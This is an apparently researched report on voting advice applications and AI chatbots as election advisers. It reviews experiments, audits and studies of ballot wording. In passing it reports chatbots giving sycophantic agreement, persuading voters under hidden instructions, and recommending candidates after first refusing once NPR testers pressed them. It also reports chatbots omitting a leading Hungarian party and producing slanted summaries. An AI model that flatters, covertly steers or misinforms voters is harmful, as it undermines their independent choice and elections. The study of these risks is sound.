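In *Quality Not Quantity*, Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025) ran an experiment with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before the 2024 European Parliament election. They offered a random half of the participants EuroMPmatch, a voting advice application that compares users with parties using real votes in the European Parliament. After the election, participants reported whether and how they had voted and took two short quizzes about the EU's parties and policies. The offer had no detectable effect on turnout, knowledge, or how many people left the party they had preferred before the election. About 18 percent of people in each group switched.

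Only about 40 percent of the people who were offered the VAA used it, which would shrink any effect on the group as a whole. But Frese and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who used it because of the offer, and found no significant effect there either. The result for knowledge is less certain. *Do online voter guides empower citizens?* (2020) reports an earlier German experiment with more than 1,000 people, in which a VAA also had no effect on turnout or vote choice, but users learned more about where the parties stood. The quizzes in the 2024 experiment came several weeks after the VAA and did not test whether people could link particular parties to particular policies, so they may have missed this kind of learning.

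Counting how many people switch parties is also a poor way to find out whether advice works, because a VAA can give users a reason to switch or a reason to stay, depending on which party it recommends. If it persuades three people to switch and three others not to, the number of switchers stays the same even though six people voted differently than they would have without it.

Frese and colleagues therefore also checked whether people voted for the party that the VAA ranked first. People often agree most with the party they already support, so just counting these votes would not show whether the VAA had an effect. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden jump in an outcome at a cut-off, in this case the score a party needs to be ranked first.

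Suppose one user matches Party A at 71 percent and Party B at 70, while another matches Party A at 70 percent and Party B at 71. They agree with Party A almost equally, but only the first user sees it at the top of her list. If support for a party rises gradually with agreement, one point should make very little difference. So if users who see a party narrowly in first place are noticeably more likely to vote for it than users who see it narrowly in second, the ranking is probably the reason.

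Frese and colleagues found that ranking a party first raised its chance of getting the user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on how they set up the analysis. They found no such increase when an extra point of agreement did not put a party first. The effect was especially strong when the top two parties clearly differed in ideology.

The estimate has some weaknesses. It is based on 10,535 user-party pairs, which come from far fewer people. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the team roughly halved the range of scores included around the cut-off. Participants also reported their own votes, and Hix had helped develop EuroMPmatch. However, the team had published its analysis plan before collecting the data.

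Frese and colleagues conclude that VAAs improve the quality of vote switching, because users moved towards parties that were closer to their views. The jump is weak support for this, because at the cut-off the first party is barely closer to the user than the second. The extra votes mostly show that being listed first attracts people. This matters for the steering objection because a designer can change which party is listed first. A different formula was enough to swap Marta's two parties, so a designer could probably change the votes of a few percent of the users who are nearly tied between parties without misstating anyone's position.

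### The 2024 election in the United Kingdom

Germann and colleagues found a better way to measure the effect of advice. Their main survey of about 3,350 British adults began about two weeks before the 2024 general election. A random half had to complete a VAA called WhoGetsMyVote to finish the survey and get paid, and nearly all of them did. The other half answered the same 25 policy questions but did not see a ranking, so the researchers could work out which party the VAA would have ranked first for each person in that half. They then compared how the two halves felt about their top-ranked parties.

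| Effect on the top-ranked party | Immediately | After about three days | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close it seems on policy (0 to 10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| How likely the user is ever to vote for it (0 to 10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Share voting for it | +3.7 points (intended) | +3 points (intended) | +1.6 points (actual, not significant) |

People believed the VAA about policy more than they acted on it, probably because they also care about leadership, performance in government and who can win. Most of the effects faded within two weeks. The estimated 1.6-point effect on actual votes was too imprecise to show whether any effect on the average voter lasted until election day. Turnout did not change at any stage.

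The effect depended on whether people had already decided how to vote. Among those with no clear voting intention beforehand, using the VAA increased the chance of voting for the top-ranked party by a statistically significant 6.7 percentage points. It had practically no effect on the vote choice of people who had already decided. The 6.7-point estimate is less certain than a result for the whole sample because it comes from a subgroup, but Germann and colleagues had planned to look for such differences before they collected the data.

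Britain's electoral system may also make the effect look smaller than it would be elsewhere. Each constituency elects one member of parliament, so someone whose favourite party cannot win there has a reason to vote for another. About 14 percent of the sample said they had voted tactically. When Germann and colleagues replaced those votes with each person's preferred party, the effect after the election rose from 1.6 to 3 points and became statistically significant. They suggest that VAAs affect votes more in countries with proportional representation, though evidence from one country cannot confirm this.

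They also ran the usual analysis on the same data, counting how many people switched parties, and found no effect, even among undecided voters. Most of the older experiments measured vote choice this way, so they are weaker evidence that people ignore the advice.

Paid survey participants may not behave like ordinary users, so Germann and colleagues ran another experiment on the public version of WhoGetsMyVote. They asked some visitors about their party preferences just before showing them the ranking and others just after. The ranking again made people more favourable to the top party, but the effect was about half as large as in the survey. The researchers think this is probably mainly because the paid participants were more attentive or understood the results better. *Do Voting Advice Applications Affect Party Preferences?* reports field experiments in five European countries in which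 users also moved towards the parties the advice favoured. There was partial evidence that undecided and less interested users moved more.

### Do users just accept the ranking?

Seeing a VAA's top recommendation does not lead most users to adopt it. In the British survey, using the VAA raised the share of people who intended to vote for their top-ranked party by only about four percentage points, and by about seven among undecided voters. These are net figures, so a few people may also have moved the other way, but the increases are far smaller than they would be if users copied the ranking onto their ballots. Many users do vote for the top-ranked party, but most of them would have done so anyway.

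That gives some support to the idea that a citizen who gets advice still makes up her own mind, but it doesn't show that she checks the advice. Someone rubber-stamps a recommendation if she would have accepted it just as readily had it been wrong, and none of these experiments tested for this by giving people deliberately wrong rankings. The decided voters who stuck to their party may never have thought about the ranking. The undecided voters who followed it may have looked carefully at the parties' positions or just picked the longest bar on the chart.

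### Why a personal adviser might have more influence

An AI adviser that knows the voter would probably have larger effects than these. A VAA uses Marta's answers to a few dozen fixed questions and shows her a chart. She cannot tell it that she supports the rent cap but is worried about what her neighbour said. An AI adviser could respond to that worry, and it could use what she had told it in earlier conversations. Researchers have begun to study language models in this role, for example in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) and *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026).

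Timing is another reason. People in the British experiment voted more than a week after seeing their ranking, and by then much of its effect on their opinions had faded. Someone who asks an AI for advice while filling in her ballot votes before the effect can fade, so the immediate effect of 3.7 points is a better guide to her case than the 1.6 points measured after the election. If the tool also pre-fills the ballot, she doesn't have to remember its recommendation.

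The experiments also tested advice about well-known parties in national or European elections, where many voters have had years to form loyalties. Few people have a settled view of a measure like Measure 12 before they read the ballot. Voters deciding on such a measure are more like the undecided voters in the British survey, so 6.7 points is probably a better starting estimate for them, and the real effect could well be larger. A VAA also shows all the parties and lets the user draw her own conclusion, whereas an AI that says "vote yes" and gives three reasons makes it easier to forget the case for no.

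There is one good reason to expect a personal AI adviser to influence voters less than a VAA does. Public agencies, broadcasters and universities run many of the popular VAAs, and voters may trust them more than a chatbot made by a technology company. Hardly anyone in the American political consultants' survey trusted chatbots on political questions. That distrust could limit a chatbot's influence if it carries over to how people vote.

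## What changes when the adviser is a chatbot?

Unlike a questionnaire, a chatbot can answer a voter's own questions and respond to her doubts, but nobody publishes a rule for how it arrives at its advice. Chatbots that researchers built to inform voters before the 2024 US elections helped users learn more about parties and ballot measures, but had little clear effect on how they voted. Chatbots instructed to promote a candidate did change people's preferences. Developers of general chatbots such as ChatGPT promise neutrality, but the chatbots often name candidates when a user insists.

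### What a conversation adds

A VAA asks every user about the same thirty or so statements. *I Need a CAVAA*, which studied VAAs with a built-in chatbot, gives the example "Dog tax should be increased." A user who doesn't know how high the tax is, or why anyone would raise it, can ask the chatbot instead of guessing or looking it up elsewhere. In early tools of this kind, researchers wrote the answers in advance, but a language model can also answer questions that nobody foresaw.

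Marta could tell a chatbot her neighbour's argument that rent caps discourage builders. It might reply that Measure 12 covers only buildings more than fifteen years old, so the owner of a new block could raise rents freely for the first fifteen years. That is true and relevant to her worry, and it is also about the best argument for a yes vote. A fair reply would add that builders may plan for longer than fifteen years, but Marta probably won't notice if the chatbot leaves this out.

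A chatbot may also have information about Marta from earlier conversations. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* describes how Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter who went through his ballot with ChatGPT, told it that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence on people at Johns Hopkins University, advises voters to hide their preferences and use incognito mode, so that the chatbot has less information about them. If Marta does this, the chatbot can still explain Measure 12, but it cannot tell her which vote suits her.

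Batista worries that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. A voter may come away more confident without having learned much. Johnson had noticed this tendency to agree and called ChatGPT a people pleaser. The CivicChats team, whose tool argues with its users about ballot measures, likewise complains that AI assistants accept the user's framing of a question and move too quickly to a tidy answer. MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily in 2024 and found the answers sensitive to steering, according to Fortune (2025).

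An experiment that counts changed votes would hardly detect this kind of agreement. If Marta leans towards no and the chatbot praises her instincts, she votes no, as she would have anyway, but she loses a chance to hear the case for yes.

A separate problem is that general chatbots have no matching rule that outsiders can study. Anyone can rerun a VAA's formula and get the same ranking, which is how researchers discovered that small design choices change the advice. A tool can ask follow-up questions and still have such a rule. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* describes adaptive questionnaires that use one to choose each question based on the user's previous answers. In Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a test of chatbots before Hungary's parliamentary election, ChatGPT put the match between one set of views and the party MSZP at 25 to 35 percent in one run and 60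 to 70 percent in another run with the same prompt.

### Chatbots built to inform

The most detailed test involved a chatbot much like the one Marta would need. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) recruited 1,463 Californians in October 2024 and assigned each of them one of three measures on the November ballot: raising the minimum wage, letting cities expand rent control, or toughening penalties for some drug and theft crimes. A random half of the participants got BallotBot, which ran on a small OpenAI model and took its answers from the state's official voter guide. The other half got the guide itself as a web page, so the two groups had the same information and differed only in how they got it.

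Participants then answered five multiple-choice questions, with the chatbot or the guide open beside the quiz, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. The groups did equally well on questions whose answers were in the first page or two of the guide. On questions that required reading further, BallotBot users got about 89 percent right, compared with 76 percent for the guide group, and took about seven seconds less per question.

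BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer to these harder questions. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that chatbots make people overconfident, though a good part of the drop may be because these users gave fewer than half as many wrong answers.

How much they learned is less clear. About a third of participants' messages to BallotBot were pasted quiz questions, so the quiz partly tested how well the chatbot could look things up. A week later, without access to either source, the two groups scored the same and gave equally good written reasons for how they meant to vote. This may not matter if Marta has the chatbot open while she fills in her ballot, but it is more relevant to the worry that citizens will lose practice in political judgement.

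About 13 percent of the guide group had gone back to the guide during that week, and a similar share of BallotBot users had gone back to BallotBot. Those who returned to BallotBot knew more facts than other BallotBot users but did not give clearly better reasons for their votes. Those who returned to the guide gave better reasons but did not know more facts. People chose for themselves whether to go back, so these differences may reflect who returned rather than any effect of returning. Still, Ash and colleagues raise the possibility that chatbots help voters understand a policy well enough to answer questions about it, but not well enough to justify a vote.

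BallotBot users showed some signs of greater interest. At the end of the survey, about 12 percent of them clicked through to information about another measure, compared with 7 percent of the guide group. They also spent about 80 percent longer than the guide group looking up a question they had said mattered to their vote. But they were no more likely to find an answer, and the chatbot could not answer roughly one in nine messages, so some of the extra time may have been due to frustration.

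BallotBot had no detectable effect on turnout, which participants reported themselves after the election. It also had no statistically significant effect on how they voted, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect larger than any in the VAA experiments. The estimated increase in yes votes was 1 point on the minimum wage measure and about 9 points on each of the other two. Each estimate came from only 218 to 262 people and had a margin of error of 11 to 13 points either way.

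In a larger experiment, researchers assigned 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas to use either an AI voter guide, which drew on nonpartisan data from Ballotpedia, or any source of election information they preferred. According to Stanford Impact Labs, the AI guide's users reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party's supporters, and they chose candidates who better fitted their policy preferences. VAAs can similarly move users towards parties closer to their views. But the two groups also read different material, so a plain Ballotpedia page might have worked as well as the conversation.

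The stronger intention to vote deserves some suspicion too, since neither BallotBot nor the randomized VAA experiments detected an increase in turnout. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that users also considered the guide unbiased. That helps predict whether people will use such a guide. But voters consult a guide because they don't already know the answers, so their ratings are poor evidence that it is accurate. The same limit applies to *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, a German study of a chatbot for the 2024 European election, which collected similar ratings from the chatbot's users.

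The political scientist Semra Sevi and her colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who did not identify with a party, the people one would expect to be easiest to sway. A chatbot talked with each of them about the issues they cared about, drawing its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, reports that users' knowledge of where the parties stood improved by about 13 percentage points on those issues and 4 points on others. Their party preferences and voting intentions barely changed.

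Sevi suspects that polarization in the United States put these young people off both parties. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot was not designed to name a best match. The team's preprint, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), describes the chatbot's information as balanced and personalized. In the British VAA experiment, by contrast, undecided voters saw a ranking of the parties, and support for the top-ranked party rose by 6.7 points. Together, the two experiments suggest that a ranking changes votes more than the facts behind it do, but they differ in too many other ways for us to be sure.

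### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Other researchers have told chatbots to take sides. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025), 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them. According to Nature Asia, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the participant's views.

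After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the think tank AEI. A 3.9-point shift does not mean that 3.9 percent of these voters changed sides, since someone who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale still votes for Trump. When a chatbot argued for the candidate a person already preferred, it strengthened that preference only slightly.

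The chatbots moved about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to The Spokesman-Review. Lin and colleagues also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, according to the peer reviews published with the paper. Such a measure is closer to Marta's decision than a presidential race is, because few voters have long-standing loyalties to one side of it.

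Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect seems to come from factual claims. When the researchers barred the chatbots from using facts, the effect fell by about half. A companion paper in Science, with about 77,000 participants in the UK and 19 language models, also found that fact-heavy arguments persuaded best, even though the claims were often wrong. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* reports that both papers found little benefit from personalizing the arguments.

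This is evidence against the common fear that an AI which knows a voter intimately will be far better at persuading her. Knowing Marta's age, job and past votes may add little. The chatbot can still answer the doubt she raises about builders without a profile of her.

### From persuading to informing

These experiments measured the effect of hearing one side from a skilled advocate, so their results do not carry over directly to a tool meant to inform. If a chatbot gives Marta five good reasons to vote yes on Measure 12, she will probably favour it more, but much of that effect should disappear if the chatbot then gives her five equally good reasons to vote no. Sevi's chatbot, which aimed for balance, barely changed anyone's vote.

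Participants in persuasion experiments have also agreed to talk to the chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps: a voter must receive a message and then accept it. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves the people it talks to by four points, but only one voter in twenty will talk to it. The average shift across all voters is then 0.2 points.

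That is reassuring about campaign chatbots but much less so about advisory aids, because people who use an aid start the conversation themselves. In the UK, 13 percent of eligible voters said they had used AI chatbots to research political issues around the 2024 general election, according to the government's AI Security Institute. A company that wanted to use its popular chatbot to favour a candidate would already have an audience.

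So the persuasion experiments are best read as measuring how much a chatbot can change voters' preferences if its operator wants it to. A few lines of instructions that the user never sees may determine whether much the same software informs or persuades. Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol who did not take part in the studies, asked in Scientific American how anyone could guard against, or even detect, a model built around an antidemocratic ideology.

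The most important detail for the comparison with AI proxies is that the chatbots swayed some participants even though all of them chose their own ratings and votes. Marking her own ballot therefore gives Marta little protection against a slanted adviser, because the slant affects her choice before she votes.

A chatbot may not need to argue openly to sway users. *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes research in which politically biased chatbots swayed users of either party after a few exchanges. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports that even biases nobody had asked for could affect readers. That finding mainly concerns how an AI words its summaries.

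Knowing more about AI may weaken the influence, according to the research Petrova describes. General distrust of AI might weaken it too. In the Caucus AI poll, 36 percent of registered voters trusted information from candidates more than information from AI, while 14 percent trusted AI more. But voters who distrust AI in general may still believe a particular answer that sounds sensible and includes many facts.

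### Asking a chatbot whom to vote for

Before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published election policies. According to NPR, Anthropic promises accurate and balanced answers. OpenAI says ChatGPT is designed not to manipulate users or hide relevant facts to nudge them. Google's policy focuses on reliable information and preventing abuse. Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes Grok, published no such policy, and Meta's does not mention its chatbot.

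NPR tested five chatbots by posing as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, an independent concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative opposed to gun regulation. All five declined when first asked whom to vote for. NPR replied that the voter was in a hurry and wanted, for example, a list of the most left-leaning candidates on abortion. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had produced a list. Claude gave one name per race. Tim Chambers, whose firm ran a separate audit of election answers in October, calls these responses "leaky refusals".

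Whether the chatbots did anything wrong is debatable, because they applied a criterion the voter had supplied, much as a VAA would. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thinks a chatbot should explain where candidates stand and never recommend one. A voter with thirty contests on her ballot and ten minutes to spare may find that unhelpful. But a chatbot that refuses and then recommends candidates anyway may be worse than one that recommends them openly. Liberties suggests that a formal refusal can make the advice that follows look more neutral and credible. The voter still isn't told how the chatbot chose the names.

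Voters also can't predict what a chatbot's advice will take into account. Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter to whom Claude recommended Karen Bass, wanted to help keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In Hungary, by contrast, Liberties found that chatbots mostly matched voters to parties by values and rarely mentioned tactical considerations.

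Liberties, a civil liberties group, gave the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini lists of political views in March 2026 and asked whom to vote for. It copied each list from one party's official positions in a Hungarian VAA's database, so each list had a correct match. The group ran every prompt ten times. Its preliminary report covers the governing party, Fidesz, and its main challenger, Tisza.

| Chatbot | Views given to it | Picked the matching party | Mentioned Tisza at all |
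|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fidesz | 5 of 10 runs | 1 of 10 runs |
| ChatGPT | Tisza | 0 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
| Gemini | Fidesz | 10 of 10 runs | 5 of 10 runs |
| Gemini | Tisza | 1 of 10 runs | 7 of 10 runs |

Ten runs per row is a small sample, but the gap between the two parties is too large to be explained by chance. In half of its runs with Tisza's views, ChatGPT said the closest match was the Democratic Coalition (DK), a small party that, according to polls, had no significant chance of reaching the 5 percent needed to enter parliament. A Tisza supporter who followed that advice would probably have wasted her vote.

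Outdated information is a likely cause, because both chatbots also kept discussing parties that were not running. Liberties found no evidence that anyone had designed the chatbots to disadvantage Tisza, but its tests could not have determined whether anyone had. The effect on voters is similar whatever the cause. A conventional VAA can also match voters badly, but it would not normally omit one of the two leading parties.

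Asking for percentages did not help. ChatGPT gave scores to many parties, including some that were not on the ballot, but never to Tisza. Gemini usually included Tisza, but it sometimes put nearly all the opposition parties at the same distance from Fidesz's views, despite their clear differences. Both chatbots often warned that no exact calculation was possible but gave figures anyway.

The citizen's final check works well when an answer leaves out a well-known party such as Tisza, because most Hungarians would notice. But several of the American voters NPR interviewed use chatbots for down-ballot races, the minor contests near the end of the ballot, because little else covers them. Voters are least able to notice a missing candidate in those races.

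### Errors about procedure and errors about candidates

An error about procedure, such as a wrong registration deadline, can prevent a citizen from voting, while an error about a candidate can change whom she votes for. Audits often report the two kinds of error together, although they have different causes and need different checks.

Procedural questions have official answers, and chatbots can get them right. In autumn 2025, States United found factual errors in 6.9 percent of Google's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's. It found none a few months later, but that second round covered only three states and a fixed set of questions. The October 2026 audit that NPR reported was much less favourable, with 5.9 percent of answers containing errors serious enough that a voter might miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines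 for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

An average can also hide who gets the bad answers. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) put 2,400 questions about voting in ten states to six models, and compared answers in English and Spanish to see whether their quality differed.

A fairly simple remedy for procedural errors is to send the voter to the office that sets the deadline. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2 percent of its answers about polling places, where it could offer little else without the voter's address. It did so in only about a third of its answers to other questions, according to States United.

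Questions about candidates are harder to answer well. Many of the mistakes are omissions, and an answer can leave out half the candidates without saying anything false. States United found that the lists of candidates for governor were incomplete in every written answer about Arizona, where at least nine people had declared, and in 44.4 percent of those about Pennsylvania. A States United researcher told CyberScoop, a technology news site, that a chatbot may name the Republican and the Democrat and leave the voter thinking nobody else is running. The answers about candidates relied heavily on Wikipedia and almost never linked to the state's election site.

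A chatbot's answers about the candidates it does name depend on its sources. NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations now write material specifically for chatbots to pick up and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimization. In the October audit, the chatbots cited less trustworthy websites when asked about attacks on a candidate, and often drew on betting markets when asked who was winning. Across all types of question, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9 percent contained either a clear error or a misleading claim.

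A citizen who casts her own vote has some protection against omissions, because the ballot lists every candidate. If Marta's chatbot told her about two candidates for mayor and the ballot lists five, she will know that it left some out, though she may not have time to learn what the other three stand for. The ballot does not protect her if the chatbot gives her the wrong registration deadline, because she may never receive a ballot if she misses the real deadline.

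## How much can an AI-written summary steer a vote?

An accurate but slanted summary of a ballot measure could probably shift its readers' support by a few percentage points, and by more if they know nothing else about the measure. That estimate comes from experiments on human-written ballot wording, because researchers do not seem to have tested how slanted AI summaries affect votes. Such a summary could easily have as much effect as a voting advice application that ranks the parties, even though a summary recommends nothing and so looks like the safest kind of advisory aid.

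### How an accurate summary can favour one side

Suppose the full text of Measure 12 contains more than the rent cap. The cap would protect only sitting tenants, and landlords could charge a new tenant anything. A new city office would enforce the cap at a cost of $4 million a year. A tenants' union estimates that a typical household covered by the cap would save $900 a year, while a landlords' association estimates that the city would lose 2,000 rental flats within ten years. A chatbot could give Marta either of these summaries:

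> Measure 12 would protect tenants in older buildings from steep rent increases. Landlords could raise a tenant's rent by no more than 3 percent a year. A tenants' union estimates that a typical household covered by the cap would save $900 a year. A yes vote limits rent increases.

> Measure 12 would create a city office, costing $4 million a year, to control rents in older buildings. Landlords could still charge new tenants any amount. A landlords' association estimates that the city would lose 2,000 rental flats within ten years. A yes vote prohibits landlords from raising a tenant's rent by more than 3 percent a year, even if their costs rise faster.

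Neither summary contains a false sentence. The first leaves out the office and the exception for new tenants, and the second leaves out the savings. One opens with protection and the other with a cost, so they give Marta different ideas of what the measure is for. Each quotes only the estimate that supports its slant. The last sentences describe the same cap, but "limits rent increases" sounds like relief and "prohibits landlords" sounds like a restriction.

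If Marta checked every sentence in either summary against the legal text, she would find nothing wrong. But she wants long-time tenants to stay and she wants more housing, and each summary addresses only one of those wishes. She would have to read the full measure or a second summary to notice what is missing.

Staying close to the legal text does not solve the problem either. The ballot description of California's Proposition 209 in 1996 said that the measure prohibited discrimination and preferential treatment by public bodies. Opponents sued because the description did not mention affirmative action, even though the measure's supporters had said publicly that its real purpose was to end it. According to *Are Ballot Titles Biased?* (Elmendorf and Spencer, 2013), an appeal court allowed the description because it repeated the measure's operative terms almost word for word. A chatbot that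 faithfully condensed the same text could easily have left out affirmative action too.

### A disagreement about Proposition 4

People who know a measure well can still disagree about what it is for. In October 2026, the American radio programme Marketplace tried using three chatbots to research a state ballot with fourteen propositions. In *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI*, the reporter says that Claude had plenty of useful information about a California campaign finance measure, but summed it up as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was really about the influence of big money in politics.

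The measure was almost certainly Proposition 4, the only one of the fourteen about campaign finance. It would let state and local governments fund candidates' campaigns with public money. Its pages in the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Repeals Prohibition Against Public Funding of Election Campaigns*, contain three more accounts of its purpose.

| Who is describing Proposition 4 | What it is about |
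|---|---|
| Claude | Giving candidates more funding choices |
| The Marketplace reporter | The influence of big money in politics |
| The official title | Repealing a ban on public funding of campaigns |
| Supporters | Letting candidates compete without relying on wealthy donors |
| Opponents | Giving politicians taxpayers' money for their own campaigns |

The reporter's account is close to the supporters', so if Claude had adopted it, the summary would have leaned further towards yes. Opponents said candidates could still take money from special interests, so the measure would not reduce the influence of big money. Claude's phrase avoids both campaigns' slogans, but, at least in Marketplace's paraphrase, it omits that the new money would be public, which is what the two sides were arguing about. *Proposition 4* (2026), from the news site CalMatters, describes the measure more plainly, as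 allowing state and local governments to set up public campaign funds.

A summary could accurately quote any of several descriptions of the cost, and the choice matters here too. The description on the ballot mentions a few hundred thousand dollars a year, which covers only a state commission's spending on answering governments' questions. In the longer guide, the nonpartisan Legislative Analyst adds that the funding programmes themselves could cost a significant amount if governments create them. Supporters put the cost at as little as $1 per resident a year, and opponents called the measure a blank check.

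Proposition 4 was trailing slightly but still undecided the day after the election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple California ballot measures remain undecided as vote tally continues* (2026). In a contest that close, even a small effect of wording could change the result.

### What ballot wording does to votes

The best available comparison for an AI summary is the short description on the ballot, which many voters read just before they decide. For a 2012 working paper, the political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan showed a national sample of American adults either a measure's official description or a plausible alternative. Elmendorf and Spencer report that the change in wording shifted support by 8 percentage points for both a same-sex marriage ban and an anti-abortion measure. It had no effect on support for a San Diego school bond, even though the alternative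 mentioned the property tax increase needed to repay it.

The results for marriage and abortion are surprising because most people already have firm views on both. Burnett told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that he and his co-author had chosen issues on which voters should have been hard to sway (Lucas, 2026, *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*).

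Burnett and Kogan also told some participants which prominent interest groups supported or opposed a measure. This roughly halved the effect of the wording, to about 4 points. An endorsement lets voters judge a measure without relying on its description. If Marta learns that the tenants' union supports Measure 12 and the landlords' association opposes it, she can guess a lot about the measure that the summaries left out.

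Background information can also reduce the effect of a question's wording. In 2021, Pennsylvanians voted on whether the legislature could end a disaster emergency without the governor's approval. In *Ballot Initiative Experiment*, Yost compared the official question with one in plainer language. Of the people who saw the official question, 25 percent answered yes, compared with 42 percent of those who saw the plain one. When participants first read some background about emergency declarations, the figures were 37 and 42 percent, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 5. This is a point in favour of chatbots, which could reduce the influence of slanted or confusing official wording by explaining the background.

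Wording can also change whether people vote on a measure. Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann gave 828 people a question about same-sex marriage under one of two titles, according to The Journalist's Resource's *State ballot questions and the power of wording*. About 39 percent voted yes under "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" and slightly more than 50 percent under "Protect Marriage". Most of the difference came from people abstaining under one title but not the other, rather than changing sides. The title had little or no effect on college graduates. Voting experience may not protect people in the same way. *Voter experience and ballot language framing effects*, an online experiment with two measures, reports that new wording drastically reduced support for one of them and that experienced voters were no more immune than others.

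These participants all answered surveys, often with little information beyond the text in front of them. A mistake in Fresno County allowed a test with real votes. Before the 2010 election, courts ordered new wording for two California propositions, but Fresno kept the old wording while the rest of the state used the new. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (2015) found that the wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about dividing tax revenue between the state and local governments. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant on Proposition 23, a fiercely contested attempt to overturn the state's global-warming law. Campaigns tell voters things that a summary leaves out, which may explain the difference. Fresno differs from the rest of California in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment,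 but it fits the survey results.

The effect of endorsements in real elections is less clear, because voters have to come across them first. Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, describe voters' use of endorsements on three ballot measures as limited. An earlier exit poll on a California renewable energy measure found that knowing the facts or the endorsements had essentially no effect on how people voted. The description on the ballot may have outweighed everything else.

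Many voters also misunderstand what they are voting on. Elmendorf and Spencer cite research by Michael Binder in which between 18 percent and more than half of voters, depending on the ballot measure, admitted to being confused. On seven measures, Binder compared votes with the voters' own policy preferences and found that confused voters were 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to vote against those preferences. On five of the seven, their mistakes roughly cancelled out. A popular summary with a consistent slant could prevent that by pushing confused voters in the same direction.

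These experiments compare two wordings, so a single slanted summary should move support by less than the full gap between them. If a balanced description would fall halfway between Burnett and Kogan's two versions, each version moved support by about 4 points. In the British experiment, a VAA ranking immediately raised support for the top party by a similar amount, 3.7 points. For an obscure local measure like Measure 12, the effect on readers could be larger.

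The effect on the result also depends on how many people read the summary. Pew found that 8 percent of adults used chatbots for election information. If that share of voters read AI summaries with the same slant, and the slant shifted their support by 4 points, total support would change by about 0.3 points. That would decide only a very close vote, although AI summaries above search results could reach many more people.

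### How language models slant summaries

Language models introduce slants when they summarize political text, but the direction varies from model to model. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined news summaries from 27 models for framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission that shape how readers interpret an event. The models' summaries often contained framing at higher rates than summaries written by people. The rates varied considerably by topic and were elevated for science and public health. This is a reason to doubt that a machine's summary is neutral by default, but a framed summary need not favour a political side.

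*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) measured the political leanings of AI-written summaries. It gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles in random order, so a balanced summary would give each group about a third. In two versions of Google's Gemma-3, more than 60 percent of the output leaned right, while in the smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 44 to 54 percent leaned left. The centre got between 4 and 22 percent, so the models underrepresented moderate views most consistently. In a summary of a ballot measure, a similar tendency might remove the qualifications and leave the two campaigns' strongest claims.

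*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found a lean in the other direction in summaries of parliamentary debates. All the Claude models tested included more of what left-of-centre parties said than of what other parties said. The researchers could detect this only after they dealt with a simpler bias, in which speaking order affected how well a summary represented each speaker. Order might also affect summaries of ballot measures, since a voter guide has to print one side's argument before the other's.

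These tests used older models, many of them small, so their percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots voters had in late 2026. None of the tests used ballot measures. But they show why Marta cannot correct for the slant by assuming that all AI leans the same way.

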